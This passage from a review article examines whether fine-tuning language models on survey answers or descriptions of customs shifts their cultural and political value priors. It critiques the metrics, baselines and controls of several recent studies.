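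He then asked nine questions fixed in advance, such as how much the model supported gay marriage on a scale from 0 to 9, and read the probabilities of the five most likely answers. On eight of the nine questions, the original model gave a single number a probability of at least 95%. The answers of both fine-tuned copies were more spread out, and sometimes centred on a different number. But the two copies had moved in similar ways, with no consistent political direction. Both supported abortion and the right to bear arms more than the original did.

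The two sets of examples must share whatever caused the shift. Terry suggests that the models simply learned to express opinions, since every example stated a blunt preference and the original model tends to deny having preferences. Alternatively, the training may have made the models less coherent. When he asked the Southern copy why it had given gay marriage a 1, it sometimes replied that it had meant 9. Random answers on this scale average 4.5, so a model that goes from consistently answering 9 to guessing will appear to have lost half its support for gay marriage.

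Terry trained each copy only once, so a second run might have moved differently. The study also doesn't rule out that content matters. When Weeber and colleagues trained models on left-wing or right-wing statements in English, the political direction of the training carried over, though their examples were about politics and covered both sides. The sports result matters mainly as a warning about baselines. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, its lower support for gay marriage could easily have been mistaken for a regional value learned from football teams. Researchers can make this mistake when they compare a fine-tuned model only with its original.

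### German and Mexican versions of six models

Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested Li and colleagues' training method on questions that were not in the training data. They trained a German and a Mexican version of six open models with 2 to 31 billion weights, after rebuilding the Mexican data without the Argentine answers. The four test questions were about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people.

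The models answered as people from five countries. Each prompt described one of up to 687 demographic groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Da Silva and colleagues first compared the model's average answer for a country with the survey's, using a distance that runs from 0 to 1. They then calculated how well the model reproduced the differences between groups,

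fidelity = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3).

Accuracy is how close the model's answers are, on average, to each group's real answers. Adaptability measures whether the model's answers differ between groups by the right amount. Structure is the correlation, across all pairs of groups, between the distances in the model's answers and those in the survey, so it shows whether the right groups differ. Fidelity is zero if any of the three is zero.

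| Change after fine-tuning, within the target country | German versions | Mexican versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average fidelity | −0.021 | −0.010 |
| Median adaptability | 0.754 to 0.496 | 0.616 to 0.421 |
| Structure | 0.000 | −0.004 |

Training on Mexican values brought the average answer 0.038 closer to the Mexican survey, or about 0.11 points on a four-point question. Training on German values moved the average written answer 0.087 further from the German survey. Fidelity rose in only 18 of the 48 comparisons for each country.

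The fall in adaptability is expected given the training loss. Every training example for Mexico has one correct answer regardless of the respondent's age or education, so the model learns to ignore both. One small Qwen model trained on full distributions of answers kept more of the variation between groups, although da Silva and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison.

A single shift shared by both adapters could produce both the Mexican gain and the German loss, so these results do not show that Mexican training moved the models towards Mexican values. If both adapters made the models report less trust, for example, the answers would move towards a country with low trust and away from one with high trust. A better test is to compare the Mexican and German versions when both answer as the same Mexican groups. Even if the Mexican version did clearly better, the result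 would be about how the model portrays Mexicans, because every prompt names a country. To learn whether the value prior had moved, the researchers would have to ask the same four questions with no persona.

Training on some groups can also worsen the fit for others. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared the Polish model Bielik-11B with survey answers from 63 demographic groups in three countries. They then fine-tuned it on the five groups it matched worst, all elderly Americans. The fit improved for all five, and the paper reports a 16.8% reduction in bias. Afterwards, the five worst groups were all elderly Chinese. The worst cases are likely to improve somewhat on any retest, because part of a very bad score is usually bad luck, but luck would not explain why the errors moved from one country to another.

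### Whether the answers fit together

Da Silva and colleagues use "structure" to mean differences between groups in their answers to a single question. This definition leaves out correlations between answers to different questions, which a model can fail to reproduce even if it matches the answers to each question separately.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned to answer as particular demographic groups, came closer than an unadapted model to the World Values Survey's answers on individual questions. But neither fine-tuning nor persona prompts reproduced the survey's correlations between questions, though persona prompts did slightly better. Fine-tuning on separate questions has no obvious way to teach these correlations, because no training example shows how one person answered two questions.

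Training on complete questionnaires might help. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) links each respondent's answers during training and tests the model on constructs and countries left out of training. Some evidence also suggests that small samples can work. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, statistical correction and fine-tuning on a survey about COVID-19 misinformation. Fine-tuning on a small pilot sample offered the best balance between matching overall answers, individual answers and the links between respondents' characteristics and their beliefs. Its performance varied across subsamples, and the pilot came from the same survey as the test, so the result does not show that relations among values transfer to new topics.

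### Twenty-two versions of one Qwen model

Different training sources might produce different results, even for the same country. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B for China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Two of their six sources came from survey answers, three from answers that other models had generated or expanded, and one from model replies that people had rated highly. The last source covered only China and Japan. Each version had between 222 and 2,060 examples, including those held out for validation.

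The comparison dataset, Re³Culture, came from 924 people in the four countries. Participants filled in the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and another based on Hofstede's dimensions. They also chose realistic questions, ranked the values that mattered for each and wrote an answer. The models answered with no persona, as a typical member of the culture, or as someone with a particular demographic profile.

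Fine-tuned models with a persona still matched the full human sample less well than random subsets of its participants did. This standard is demanding because everyone in a subset is also in the full sample. The expected distance from the full sample is about 18% smaller for a subset of 20% than for an equally large group of new participants, and two-thirds smaller for a subset of 80%. Comparing the models with the smallest subsets is therefore fairer than comparing them with larger ones.

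Assigning a cultural or demographic role also improved the match for fine-tuned models. If training had already given a model Japanese values by default, telling it to answer as a Japanese person should have added little. So the training probably did not fully replace the original prior, at least as the Schwartz questionnaire measures it.

A better questionnaire score may also be a poor predictor of the advice a model gives. Yao and colleagues used people's questionnaire answers to predict which of two values each person would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Priorities depended heavily on the subject. On average, people ranked conformity above self-direction for questions about law and justice, and well below it for personal life choices. Participants chose value labels, mostly from a prepared list, and a language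 model sorted these into Schwartz's ten values, which must have added some noise. Even so, a developer who trains Qwen until it matches Japanese questionnaire answers should not expect it to give advice that Japanese people would agree with.

### Survey answers compared with descriptions of customs

If abstract answers guide conduct so weakly, descriptions of conduct might make better training data. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for ten cultures on three sources, separately and in combination: survey answers prepared with Li and colleagues' method, Wikipedia articles, and NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms. They then tested whether the models could identify offensive text in each culture's language.

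Training on survey data raised the base Llama 3.1 8B model's average score from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100. It also reduced the share of unusable replies from 20.1% to 14.7%, which would raise the score even if the model had learned nothing about any culture. In the Instruct version, unusable replies fell from 21.2% to 10.8% but the score dropped from 30.0 to 28.0, so its usable answers had probably become less accurate. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the training made the models better at following instructions rather than at understanding values.

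Their general knowledge test supports that reading. On subjects such as biology and mathematics, the base model scored 35.1 before training. After survey training in English, it scored 48.7 with the Bengali adapter and 19.7 with the Turkish one. Bangladeshi opinions about family and religion can't have taught the model these subjects, so the adapters must have changed how it handles multiple-choice questions, which value surveys also use.

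To test whether each adapter suits its own culture best, the researchers calculated

C-DIST = (1/n) Σ_i (M_ii / max_j M_ji),

where M_ji is the score of the adapter for culture j on the test for culture i. For Llama Instruct, adding NormAd to the survey data raised C-DIST from 0.76 to 0.89 and the offensiveness score by 11 points. For Gemma and Qwen, C-DIST rose by only 0.02 and the offensiveness scores hardly changed. The paper describes the benefit of adding narratives as consistent, but that is true only of NormAd. Adding Wikipedia to the survey data slightly lowered C-DIST for Gemma and Qwen, and adding both lowered it further.

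C-DIST has a more basic flaw as a measure of distinctiveness. It would be exactly 1 if all ten adapters were identical, because each M_ii would equal the highest score in its column. Qwen's 0.92 after survey training could therefore mean that its adapters suit their own cultures well, or that they hardly differ. The matching adapter's average advantage over the other nine would distinguish these cases, because it would be zero for identical adapters.

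### Local customs and false claims about them

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models give advice that fits local customs. It used 9,261 situations drawn from descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands over a wrapped present, and the documented custom is to open it later. The models gave advice in their own words, and two other models judged whether it fitted the custom. Before any training, the models gave suitable advice 58% to 75% of the time when told the country. When they only had to choose between two options, they were right 76% to 87% of the time, so the multiple-choice test overstated how well their own advice fitted local customs.

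The researchers then fine-tuned three models on answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written for 67 of the countries. In one version, the training prompts named only the country. In another, some prompts also stated a value, a true custom, or a false custom. When the custom was false, the target answer corrected it. The table shows the percentage of suitable answers.

| Model and training | Country named, seen in training | Country named, not seen | With a true custom, seen | With a false custom, seen |
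|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 58.6 | 60.2 | 93.3 | 17.3 |
| Llama, country only | 70.4 | 67.0 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama, with corrections | 70.1 | 68.2 | 86.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, original | 63.9 | 62.5 | 93.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemma, country only | 73.9 | 70.5 | 99.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemma, with corrections | 71.5 | 70.4 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
| Qwen, original | 73.7 | 73.7 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen, country only | 78.2 | 77.3 | 100.0 | 15.3 |
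| Qwen, with corrections | 76.8 | 74.4 | 90.0 | 92.4 |

Training on the country alone raised the score by 4.5 to 11.8 points for countries in the training data. But the score also rose by 3.6 to 8.0 points for the eight countries that the researchers had left out, so more than half of the gain can't come from learning a particular country's customs. Part of it may come from customs that neighbouring countries share. The models may also have learned to make more use of a country's name, or to write advice more like DeepSeek's.

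The same training made the models more likely to accept a false claim about a custom. When falsely told that Indonesians open presents immediately, a model would usually advise doing so, even if it had answered correctly without that claim. Arif and colleagues showed that the models still had the correct knowledge. When they blocked the original Llama and Gemma from accessing the false statement, the models gave the right answer in 86% to 89% of the cases they had answered correctly from the country's name alone.

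Adding corrections to the training data solved most of this problem but lowered scores by 5 to 7 points when the stated custom was true. The researchers attribute the improvement to models detecting the conflict and giving the statement less weight. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that ignored the false custom completely would do about as well as with the country's name alone. All three models did 15 to 16 points better than that, so the false custom must have helped, probably by showing which behaviour was at issue and which answer to reverse. DeepSeek wrote all the false customs as direct opposites of the true ones, so the models may partly have learned how this benchmark constructs its errors. False claims that people have actually made about a country would be a better test.

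### Telling a changed prior from a learned test

Most of these studies name a country or culture in the test prompt, so they measure how well a model adapts to that information. A study of the prior would leave the country out and would need better controls than the original model. Researchers could train three copies of Llama on the same questions, one with Indonesian answers, one with German answers, and one with the Indonesian answers shuffled among questions that use the same scale. The shuffled training data would contain each option exactly as often as the unshuffled Indonesian data, so the third copy could learn the format and any general tendency to agree, but not what Indonesians think about a particular subject.

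If x is the average answer to untrained questions, the effect of the content is

x(Indonesian answers) − x(shuffled answers).

In a hypothetical example, the original model might average 2.0 on economic questions, the Indonesian copy 2.4 and the shuffled copy 2.3. In a persistence score, the whole 0.4 change would count as movement of the prior, although only 0.1 of it depends on what Indonesians believe. The German copy would show whether that 0.1 is specific to Indonesia. Each copy needs several training runs because runs on the same data can differ.

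The same contrast should then appear when the answer options are reordered, when the questions are reverse-keyed, and when the model gives advice without any options. If it appears only in the format used for training, the model has learned only how to answer in that format. A change in the prior is the better explanation if the contrast appears in every format without any mention of Indonesia.

None of this would be expensive. Li and colleagues paid about $6 to fine-tune each version of GPT-3.5, and Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik in under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. Da Silva and colleagues have released their trained models, so anyone could compare the German and Mexican versions without giving either one a persona.
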